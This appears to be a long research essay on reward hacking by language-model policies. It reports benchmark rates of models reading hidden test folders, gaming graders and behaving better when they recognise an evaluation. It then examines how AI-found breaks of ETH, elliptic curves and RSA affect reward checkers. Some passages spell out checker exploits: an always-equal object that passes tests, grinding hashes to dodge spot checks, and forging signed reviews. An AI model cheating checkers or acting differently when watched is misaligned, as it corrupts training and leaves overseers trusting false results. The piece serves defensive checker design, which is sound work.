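Obscure bugs matter less if models almost never look for exploits. Measurements of how often they look range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and even more on the test.

In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's o3 on general autonomy and AI research tasks. It found that the model tried to cheat in between 1% and 2% of all task attempts, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. A policy that cheats in 1% of episodes has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 episodes. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives models natural opportunities to take shortcuts in long tasks, found rates of shortcut-taking from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

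Such rates usually depend on a person or another model recognising the cheating. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided this by placing a folder with the solution and the hidden tests in each of 89 programming environments and using software to record whenever a model opened those files. They ran five models on every task with five levels of warning, 2,225 runs in total. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the model used the folder under three of these levels.

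| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the middle column the most realistic, because developers can tell a model not to cheat but can't name exploits they don't know about. For most models, a general warning cut the rate by roughly half. With that warning in place, the models cheated more on harder tasks, and half of those that cheated did so in the first quarter of the run. Training would also reinforce cheating more on harder tasks, because an exploit has the largest advantage over honest work there.

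The rates are a lower bound on all cheating, because the software detected only use of the folder. The rates from runs without a warning are harder to interpret, because a note in the folder described the files as material for validating the benchmark but didn't forbid anyone to open them. In one run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which is much less worrying than cheating and hiding it.

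The folder was also easy to find, so this experiment mainly measures a, the chance that a model uses an exploit it comes across. It gives little information about f for an exploit that is hard to find.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in the first, where passing the tests meant violating the instructions, but none cheated on more than 2% in the second. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four in the folder experiment and the least on the first benchmark. A model's cheating rate in one experiment therefore doesn't measure its general tendency to cheat.

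Reported cheating rates can also be low because nobody looked closely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the runs that passed involved cheating. Earlier audits in this area had found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. The strictest instructions reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

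### Why the newest models score lower

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results suggesting that some developers had made real progress. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

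The seven lowest cheating rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These results compare models with one another, not with their predecessors. Different tests give such different rates that the gap between the 0.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.5% in the folder experiment doesn't show that OpenAI cut cheating by a factor of 40.

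There is some evidence that cheating has fallen on the same test. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) deliberately offered models a shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. On a wider benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

Harder training environments might explain the differences between models in Gray Swan's results, but harder test environments can't, since all the models faced the same scenarios. If a developer removes exploits from training, the policy earns less reward for looking for them, so its tendency to look may never grow. A developer could also train the policy directly to be honest, or punish cheating that monitors catch. All of these would lower a, and the scores don't show which ones the companies used.

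Models may also behave better because they recognise the test. In another part of the experiment, peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model seems to behave better when it believes someone is measuring it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from noticing that a situation looks like a test.

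Anthropic's measurements also support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The company based this on readings of the model's internal activity. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

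The experiment most relevant to obscure exploits used an ordinary programming task whose checker had a real flaw, which Fable 5.2 exploited. After reading more of the model's work, peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 exploited weak checkers about as often as Opus 5.5 did, and that the large improvement was limited to obvious, deliberately placed shortcuts. This was a few days' work on a handful of environments, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's models, which had the lowest rates.

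The fall in cheating on obvious shortcuts is probably partly a real change in disposition, which is useful. If a policy looks for exploits in 1% of episodes instead of 30%, it takes about 30 times as long on average to find one. But training can still raise a low starting rate. In a million training episodes with shortcuts as easy to find as Gray Swan's, a policy that cheated 0.8% of the time would cheat about 8,000 times, and the training algorithm would reinforce every attempt that the checker accepted.

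## Whether hardness assumptions survive AI that does mathematics

Relying on a hardness assumption is safer than relying on a bug staying undiscovered, because many capable people have tried to overturn the assumption and failed. But the protection still depends on the attacker knowing no more than they did. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that gives any file a 256-bit fingerprint. Two different files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, must exist. A short program that prints them must therefore exist too, but nobody can write it because nobody knows the files. Collisions are hard to find only in the sense that nobody knows how to find them, and until recently the people looking had little help from machines. In late 2026, AI models disproved a famous hypothesis about hardness and found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

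### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns *3-SAT*, a puzzle about logical formulas such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d).

Each bracket contains at most three variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every bracket. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The known algorithms were much faster than trying them all, but the exponent in their running times always grew in proportion to n.

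In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which is that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. Researchers used it to show that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithm if ETH is true, by proving that a fast algorithm for any of them would give one for 3-SAT.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own disproof less than six hours later, according to a timeline by the Japanese engineer 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA was broken?"). The companies' models had found algorithms that count a formula's solutions in

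2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The ratio of log log n to √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε, however small.

The ratio shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.97 for a million variables, so the algorithm gains almost nothing over trying every choice. The ratio doesn't fall to 0.1 until there are about 2^20,000 variables.

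*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the algorithm is slow. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables, rewrites the network as a sum of simpler ones, merges groups of tables and repeats. Each round multiplies the work per bit by about 0.7 but squares the number of tables needed. Starting from ten tables, five rounds would need 10³² tables and still leave the work per bit at about 18% of its original level.

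Majdoddin calculated how many variables a formula needs before this algorithm overtakes the best older ones. For general 3-SAT the number was about 2^(2.2 trillion), which Majdoddin's improvements lowered to about 2^(8.6 billion). Even for formulas with only as many brackets as variables, the improved figure is 2^420, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class built on the same plan can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a usable algorithm would need a new idea rather than better constants.

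The disproof doesn't refute P ≠ NP. ETH implies P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would take far fewer than 2^(εn) steps, but P ≠ NP doesn't imply ETH. For a million variables, an n³-step algorithm would take 10¹⁸ steps, whereas the new formula gives about 2^970,000.

Most results that relied on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time O(2^(n^(1−ε))) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis because their exponent grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every such ε. For many problems where ETH ruled out a certain exponent, the older hypothesis rules out one that is smaller by an arbitrarily small amount. Brunner and colleagues also discuss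 weaker hypotheses to use if this one fails.

Everyday encryption never relied on ETH, because ETH concerns only the hardest formulas and cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances. But people had believed ETH for 27 years, and within days of the disproof other researchers were applying the same methods to a problem that does protect everyday encryption.

### A new algorithm for elliptic curves

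In cryptography, an *elliptic curve* is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation modulo a prime, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, adding the point P = (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), adding P again gives (10, 6), and seven copies of P add up to (0, 6). A user could keep the number 7 secret and publish (0, 6).

In real systems the secret number has about 256 bits. Its owner can use repeated doubling to compute the public point in a few hundred additions. An attacker has to work out how many copies of P add up to the public point. This is the *elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem*.

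The standard attack takes far fewer steps than trying every number. Suppose the secret is below a million. The attacker lists the first 1,000 multiples of P, then repeatedly subtracts 1,000P from the public point until the result is on the list. This takes about 2,000 steps, or twice the square root of a million. For an N-bit secret, attacks of this kind take about 2^(N/2) steps, which is 2^128 for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve.

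At the end of October, Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum released a preprint with an algorithm whose expected running time is

2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4))),

where b is the number of bits in the curve's prime, as kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item, reports. One version of the preprint carries the date 29 October. The algorithm relies on OpenAI's counting method from the disproof of ETH, so the second result depends on the first. A preprint by Kaarelson does something similar with Anthropic's method.

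Again, the formula makes the attack look more threatening than it is. For b = 256, b / (log b)^(1/4) is about 152. If the hidden constant were 1, the new attack would take 2^152 steps on P-256, more than the 2^128 steps of the existing attack. It would be faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits. If the constant were 2, the keys would have to be longer than 2^256 bits.

The cryptography preprint server ePrint received paper 2026/3020 on 24 November. In it, Liu, Zhang and Ren solve the same problem in subexponential time without using random choices, and their algorithm also depends on OpenAI's construction. People on social media announced that ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves, had been broken. 菅野 worked through the procedure for P-256 and found that one stage of exhaustive search would by itself take far more computation than the whole standard attack. That is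 a good reason not to lower the estimate of 2^128 steps because of this method, though 菅野 doesn't rule out a faster way to do the counting.

### The NSA's warning

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

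The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They didn't name the affected schemes, and they are withholding their methods. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

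British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Hurst reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable, under which organisations with critical systems should finish their most important changes by 1 January 2031 and most others can take a measured approach. This is compatible with the NSA's urgency, because replacing cryptography takes years and an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical. Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets to keep for 75 years or more.

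Experts disagree about what the NSA's wording implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, for Ed25519-type signatures, and for "pairing-based" schemes, most of which also provide about 256 bits. It did not list RSA. It also accepted combining a 256-bit curve with a post-quantum scheme, contrary to its own earlier advice, and Valsorda takes this as a sign of haste. He infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers because the agencies reported no leap in quantum hardware.

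Hurst doubts that the list reveals so much. The NSA was already recommending P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more before this advisory, so both would probably be on the list even if nobody had found an attack. He also notes that the agencies named no algorithms and gave no figures for how much security was lost or what resources an attack would need.

Hurst is right that the official wording doesn't settle the matter, but what has come out since favours Valsorda. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense that an attack needs less computation than expected. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook passed on speculation that a new algorithm reduces the number of steps needed to attack an N-bit curve from 2^(N/2) to 2^(N/3) and doesn't affect RSA. But Matthew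 Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk.

If Cook's figure is right, P-256 would now give about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and an attack would take about seven trillion times fewer steps. P-384 would fall from 192 bits to 128, the level intended for P-256. Such a weakening would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384, but it remains a rumour. Marin Ivezic, another writer whom Tsai quotes, heard from his sources that the laboratory expects to need at least six months to demonstrate the attack.

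Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that the NSA dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms in 2015, and suspects that the agency already knew of the weakness. The 2015 date also supports Hurst's point that the list is older than the AI discoveries. Wang's theory is hard to test while the attack is secret.

### A separate result about lattices

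Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards for agreeing on keys and for signing. Both rely on the difficulty of finding certain short steps between points in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys small, the standards use "structured" lattices, which follow a repeating pattern.

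Anthropic's attack suggests that the pattern makes structured lattices weaker than unstructured ones. The attack needs a quantum computer, which Bellovin estimates would have to be noticeably larger than the universe. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic sees no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

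Much of the early coverage, including Otto's article, presented the NSA's warning as a response to this attack. The companies have since said that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the attack, and the NSA is telling people to adopt the same schemes that the lattice papers concern. Valsorda finds the papers reassuring because they show that AI laboratories have looked for attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best they found. This is fair evidence about what the models of 2026 can do, but it would be stronger if the laboratories published how hard they had tried.

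### How SIKE failed

People had overturned assumptions of this kind before AI did. SIKE, a post-quantum key-agreement scheme, relied on the assumption that it is hard to find a secret map between two elliptic curves, a problem cryptographers proposed in 2011. It survived years of scrutiny in NIST's competition, and NIST advanced it to another round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys for the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

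The attack on SIKE used extra information that the scheme's users had to publish, namely where the secret map sends certain points. It didn't solve the general problem of finding maps between curves, which still appears to be hard. SIKE had therefore relied on a narrower and younger problem than its name suggested. The attack also used a theorem published in 1997 that nobody had previously connected with SIKE. An AI model trained on most of the mathematical literature may be unusually good at making such connections.

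Wang mentions SIKE as the standard argument for combining a new scheme with an older one, so that an attacker has to break both. That argument looks weaker if the older scheme is based on elliptic curves.

AI's earlier successes in cryptography were also against young or deliberately weakened targets. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that in July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on HAWK, a signature scheme still under evaluation. It also found a new attack on a version of the AES encryption standard cut from 10 rounds to 7. Neither attack affected a system in use. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from the mid-1980s and has been heavily used and closely studied since, so the December announcement is a stronger reason not to treat a scheme's age as evidence of its security.

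### When theory and practice disagree

An asymptotic result describes how the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the problem. Such a result can change the theory without weakening practical security, which depends on the computation needed at one particular size. The ETH algorithms, the Bochum algorithm and the lattice attack all changed the theory in late 2026, but none of them reduces the computation needed to attack a system that anyone uses.

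The rumoured attack on elliptic curves would take 2^(N/3) steps, which is still exponential in N. A theorist would therefore keep the problem in the same broad class, but a 256-bit key would lose a third of its bits of security. RSA keys can weaken without any new theorem, because people run old algorithms on better hardware. The attack on SIKE runs in polynomial time and finishes within an hour, so SIKE failed both in theory and in practice.

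To tell whether a reward checker is still safe, its developer needs to estimate how much computation an attack needs at the problem size the checker uses. A report that a hardness hypothesis has been broken isn't enough to settle this, and the computation needed may have changed even if no one has reported asymptotic progress.

### Which reward checkers depend on hardness

Many of the designs for binding a stronger policy need no hardness assumption at all, as the table shows.

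| Design | What must be hard for the policy |
|---|---|
| Exact certificate or Lean proof | Nothing |
| Spot checks with truly random choices | Nothing |
| Doubly-efficient or prover-estimator debate | Nothing, but the opponent must be capable enough |
| Rewindable proof | Nothing, but the developer must be able to restore the policy's whole state |
| Spot checks with choices from a generator program | Predicting the generator |
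| Stored fingerprint of the correct output | Finding another file with that fingerprint |
| Proof with a hash-based commitment | Finding two inputs with the same fingerprint |
| Human judgements with digital signatures | Forging a signature, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint |

The spot checks appear twice because computers usually produce "random" numbers with a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence, which a policy might learn to predict. Hardware that measures physical noise removes the need for such a program at little cost.

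Signed judgements are the design most at risk from the December news. Suppose a developer has reviewers sign their judgements with Ed25519, which uses a 256-bit curve. A policy that could compute a reviewer's secret key from the public key could forge that reviewer's judgements. The developer could switch to ML-DSA. If the checker and the reviewers belong to the same company, the company could instead store the genuine judgements on a machine that the policy can't reach and have the checker look them up there.

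Designs that use fingerprints are safer. No attack that the AI companies have published breaks a standard fingerprint function, and the new 3-SAT algorithms don't help break one either. A formula describing SHA-256 has tens of thousands of variables, far too few for those algorithms to offer any advantage.

Guan and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that the fast proof systems used in blockchains rest on unproved assumptions, from standard ones about fingerprint functions to more aggressive ones chosen for speed. They doubt that it is prudent to rely on such assumptions to oversee AI, because AI is putting them under growing scrutiny. Their own rewindable proofs use no cryptography. Their argument is strongest against the aggressive assumptions, which are young and specialised, like SIKE's. For a standard fingerprint function, it is a reason to have a replacement ready.

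Reward checking also has an advantage over encryption. A message encrypted today may have to stay secret for decades, so an attack discovered in 2040 can still do harm. A commitment in a training episode has to hold only until the check is finished. If someone breaks the fingerprint function a year later, the policy can't use the break to gain reward from that episode. The danger is that a break already exists and the developer doesn't know about it.

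### Whether a policy could use an unknown break

That danger used to seem remote, because people assumed that an academic or an intelligence agency would find a break long before a model in training did. In 2026 the discoveries came from unreleased models at the companies that build them, and the researchers testing those models recognised what the models had found. But during ordinary training, a model might work out an attack while doing another task, in one of millions of episodes that nobody reads.

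A policy can benefit from a break only if it can carry it out. Suppose the rumour about curves is correct, and forging an Ed25519 signature takes about 2^85 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need more than a billion years, so even a policy that knew the method couldn't use it within an episode. In many coding environments, though, a policy could carry out a break like the one that ended SIKE, which took an hour on one processor core.

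The policy would also have to find the method, and reward would help little, because a forged signature that is nearly correct gets no reward. The policy would have to reason its way to a break or recall one from its training in mathematics. That seems unlikely in any single episode. But the models that disproved ETH show that such reasoning is now possible, and once an episode succeeded, training would reinforce the method.

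In most environments, a policy would find an easier exploit, such as a hidden file, a bug in the grading script or a misleading argument, long before it attacked the cryptography. Breaking a hardness assumption becomes attractive only when developers have removed nearly all the easier exploits, which is also when they are most likely to trust the checker.

Secrecy makes the problem worse for developers outside Anthropic and OpenAI, who now have to choose assumptions without knowing exactly which ones have failed. The two companies have good reason to withhold their methods, since publishing them would help attackers before other organisations could change their systems. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Schneier expects open models to catch up within months, and Wang expects a Chinese model to find the same result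 within a year. Developers could be training such a model against a checker whose weakness they don't know about.

As a precaution, those developers can put a few false claims among the training tasks and ask the policy to prove them. A false claim has no valid proof, so an accepted proof would show that some part of the checker had failed. A policy that recognised the false claims could decline to cheat, so a lack of accepted proofs would be weaker evidence about the checker than an accepted proof would be.

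For hash-based commitments, the developer could also use the idea of restoring a saved state. After the policy has sent its root, the checker asks for entry 80 and records the answer. It then restores the policy to its state just before that request, asks for entry 5, and asks for entry 80 again. If the two values for entry 80 differ and both fit the root, the two answers together contain a hash collision, which the developer can confirm in a fraction of a second.

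Using two unrelated fingerprint functions at once takes even less extra work. If the policy has to commit to its record under both, changing an entry later requires two inputs that collide under both functions, so a mathematical discovery about one of them wouldn't be enough. The policy would do somewhat more work per entry and the checker would read fingerprints twice as long, but this is little extra work compared with switching to the statistically sound protocols.

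## Whether a checker's safety margin can be stated in compute

A developer can't apply the definition of binding without a value for the budget t. Cryptographers routinely estimate such budgets. A bank can look up roughly how much compute an attack on its signatures would take, compare that with what an attacker could obtain, and choose a longer key if the gap, called the *security margin*, is too small. A developer of training environments would like to make a similar claim, such as "fooling this checker would take a thousand times as much compute as the whole training run".

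### Security with numbers in it

Early definitions in cryptography gave no such figures. The definition of a one-way function, for example, describes how an attacker's chances shrink as inputs get longer, but doesn't specify whether 1,000 bits are enough. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (1996), by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, put numbers into the definitions, in the form already used here for Rabin's signatures and for binding. A scheme is *(t, ε)-secure* if no attacker that uses at most *t* units of compute succeeds with probability above *ε*. Cryptographers call this approach *concrete security*.

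Concrete security also shows how much protection a reduction loses. Bellare and Rogaway examined a simple RSA signature scheme in which the signer hashes each message before applying the secret key. They proved that if an attacker computes hashes and requests signatures q times in total, the chance of a forgery is at most q times the chance of breaking RSA itself in about the same time. A well-funded attacker can compute 2^60 hashes, so if the chance of breaking RSA is 2^−100, the proof guarantees only that the chance of a forgery is below about 2^−40. Bellare and Rogaway then designed a scheme whose proof has almost no such loss.

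People usually combine t and ε into one number. A scheme has k *bits of security* if t/ε is at least 2^k for every known attack. Someone who guesses a million (about 2^20) of the 2^128 possible keys succeeds with probability 2^−108, so the ratio is 2^128 and the scheme has 128 bits of security against guessing. Each extra bit doubles the work. The number is based on the best published attack, so a better attack would lower it.

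To choose a key size, a designer estimates the most computation an attacker could do while the secret still matters, then picks a size at which the best known attack would need far more. A billion computers, each making a billion guesses a second, would need about ten trillion years to try 2^128 keys. No realistic attacker could do that much computation, yet Valsorda notes that the NSA's current rules for national security systems aim for 256 bits throughout. The extra margin is there in case someone finds a better attack. If the rumour about elliptic curves is right, a smaller extra margin has already protected users of P-384.

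### Two factoring records in sixteen days

An RSA key needs far more than 128 binary digits to give 128 bits of security, because factoring is much faster than guessing. The best known method for large keys, the *number field sieve*, first collects billions of relations between numbers (sieving), then solves a huge system of equations to combine them into a factorisation. A standard formula converts key length into bits of security. Cook's post *New RSA number factored* gives 74 bits for an 862-bit key.

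Until September 2026, the largest number publicly factored from a well-known list of RSA challenges had 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the work at roughly 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core), spread over tens of thousands of machines. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's write-up, puts the run at about 4,900 days of work by GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once), worth about $414,000. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number using Claude and idle GPUs, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

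| Key length | Bits of security by the formula | Work in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 72 | 2,700 core-years (2020) |
| 862 bits | 74 | 13.4 GPU-years (3 September 2026) |
| 896 bits | 75 | About 30 GPU-years (19 September 2026) |
| 1,024 bits | 80 | None |
| 2,048 bits | 110 | None |

Both records used known factoring algorithms, and AI coding agents helped adapt existing software to GPUs. Lu estimated that sieving cost about a tenth as much as with the best previously public method. Engineering alone therefore reduced the margin by about 3.3 bits, because 2^3.3 is about 10.

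The formula's estimate was fairly close to the measured difference between the two records. It rates the 896-bit number about 2.6 times as hard as the 862-bit one, and the second run took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years, though the GPUs may have differed. It also suggests that a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record, or about 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs could do that in about a month.

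In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, further weakened 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports one improvement in factoring these keys and another in forging signatures. Nobody has proved that forging an RSA signature requires factoring, so the compute needed for each attack can fall separately, and a safety margin against one doesn't guarantee a margin against the other.

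*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, extrapolates that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit record. That would be about a trillion GPU-years, so losing 3.3 bits makes no practical difference at this key size.

All these figures are rough. The 2,700 core-years used in 2020 come to about 2^67 clock cycles, about a thirtieth of the work that 72 bits suggests. A five-bit error hardly matters when the margin is 35 bits, but it could eliminate a small margin.

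The estimates also depend on attackers publishing their costs. Anyone can confirm that the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) multiply to the challenge number, but no one can tell from the primes how much work it took to find them. When Lu first announced the 862-bit result, Scientific American could learn almost nothing about the method beyond a remark about paper and pencil. Others could properly update their estimates only after Lu published the technical details six days later.

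### What a policy has to spend

A similar calculation for a reward checker starts with the policy's budget, which has at least three parts. The number of episodes limits how many answers the policy can submit for reward. The number of *tokens* (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in each episode limits how much the policy can reason before each answer. The third part is the knowledge that earlier training stored in the policy's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

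If the policy can run programs, tokens are a poor measure of its effort, because one short command can start an hour of computation. Suppose a checker stores a 64-bit fingerprint of the correct output file. In each episode, the policy can use a computer for an hour to test a billion files a second, which comes to 3.6 × 10¹² files per episode, or 3.6 × 10²¹ over a billion episodes. Each wrong file has a one in 2^64 chance of matching, so the policy could find about 200 wrong files that pass. With a 256-bit fingerprint, its chance of finding even one is about 2^−184.

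For attacks that rely on brute search, the developer can also compare the number of operations an attack needs with the number used in the entire training run. If training takes 10²⁷ operations, or about 2⁹⁰, an attack that needs 2¹²⁸ operations would take about 300 billion times as much compute. The developer can rule out such an attack without knowing exactly how the policy divides its effort.

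A policy's knowledge can't be converted into operations in this way. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint (a collision) should take about 2^128 steps, but a policy that had memorised such a pair could write it out in a few dozen tokens. Cryptographers face a version of this problem because a short program that prints a collision must exist for every fixed fingerprint function. A strict reading of "no attacker that spends at most t" would therefore make all such functions insecure. In *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006), Rogaway proposes asking for an explicit reduction, which lets anyone who actually has an attack on the larger system use it to produce a collision.

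This works for SHA-256 because people know what an attacker would have to discover and have good reason to think that nobody has discovered it. A developer can't say the same about a new grading script, because the policy may already have learned a trick that defeats it from training text about another script.

### When the number of episodes is enough

With a statistically sound proof, the bound holds for every policy, regardless of how many tokens it uses or what it knows, so only the number of attempts submitted to the checker matters.

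Suppose the soundness error is 2^−40 and training lasts 10⁹ episodes. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the *union bound*. So

Pr[ any false acceptance ] ≤ 10⁹ × 2^−40 ≈ 0.0009.

The chance of any false acceptance during the run is less than one in a thousand. This bound holds even if the episodes aren't independent, because fresh random questions keep the chance in each episode at or below 2^−40, whatever the policy has learned.

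A developer can also start from an acceptable risk and choose the number of bits to meet it, as with the length of a cryptographic key. Keeping the same overall risk over a trillion episodes would take about 50 bits instead of 40. In the statistically sound protocols from *How to Avoid Debate* and from Guan and colleagues, each added bit halves the error, while the checker's time grows in proportion to the number of bits. In the digit experiment, where a false record contained about 31% wrong answers, going from 40 to 50 bits would raise the number of questions from about 76 to about 95.

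Forty bits would be much too few for Flock, the proof system that Guan and colleagues adapted to restore saved states. Flock's prover sends a single proof that anyone can check later, so it has to compute the checker's "random" questions itself, by hashing its own messages. A cheating prover can keep changing details and recomputing the questions until they no longer expose the lie. At a billion attempts a second, 2^40 attempts take about 18 minutes, and the checker sees only the successful one. Flock's default settings are therefore meant to make this search take 2^128 work.

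In the rewindable version, the prover gets one attempt per run and the checker sees it, so 2^−40 is small enough. Reaching 128 bits would take about 240 questions in the digit experiment. If each question took a person a minute, one proof would take four hours instead of about 80 minutes.

A developer could easily lose this advantage. The earlier spot check sampled 200 random entries from a table of 10,000, a tenth of them wrong. Suppose the developer wants reproducible results and so uses a hash of the table to choose the entries. A policy that knows the procedure can keep altering its wrong entries until the hash selects none of them, then submit only that version. This takes about two billion attempts, or half an hour at a million attempts per second.

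The soundness error also covers only the protocol. Guan and colleagues add an error of about 2^−42 from reading a small sample of the encoded record to one of about 2^−41 from the questions to the judge. A developer has to add the chance of a failure elsewhere. If there is a 1% chance that the policy can exploit a bug in the sandbox, the overall bound is about 1%, and raising the protocol from 40 bits to 128 would barely lower it.

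### Why an ordinary checker has no key length

An ordinary test suite or grading model has no soundness error for this calculation. Its developer would have to estimate a margin from how much compute known attacks require, as cryptographers do with RSA.

RSA has a short list of serious attacks and a formula for how much compute the best one needs. Ways to cheat a grading script include editing the tests, finding the answer in a leftover file, recognising the test inputs and persuading a model that gives part of the score. Each takes some amount of compute, but the developer learns how much only after someone thinks of the method. No single setting makes them all harder, either. Doubling the number of tests makes it harder to recognise every input, but adds no work for a policy that replaces the whole test file.

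One insight can also replace an enormous search. Suppose a Python test passes if the policy's output equals the expected value. The policy can define an object that Python treats as equal to everything, and return it. The definition takes about 35 characters. With 95 printable characters, random typing would need around 95³⁵, or 2^230, attempts to produce it. A programmer who knows the trick can type it in ten seconds. So the test's security against this exploit is either far above 128 bits or close to zero, depending on what the attacker knows.

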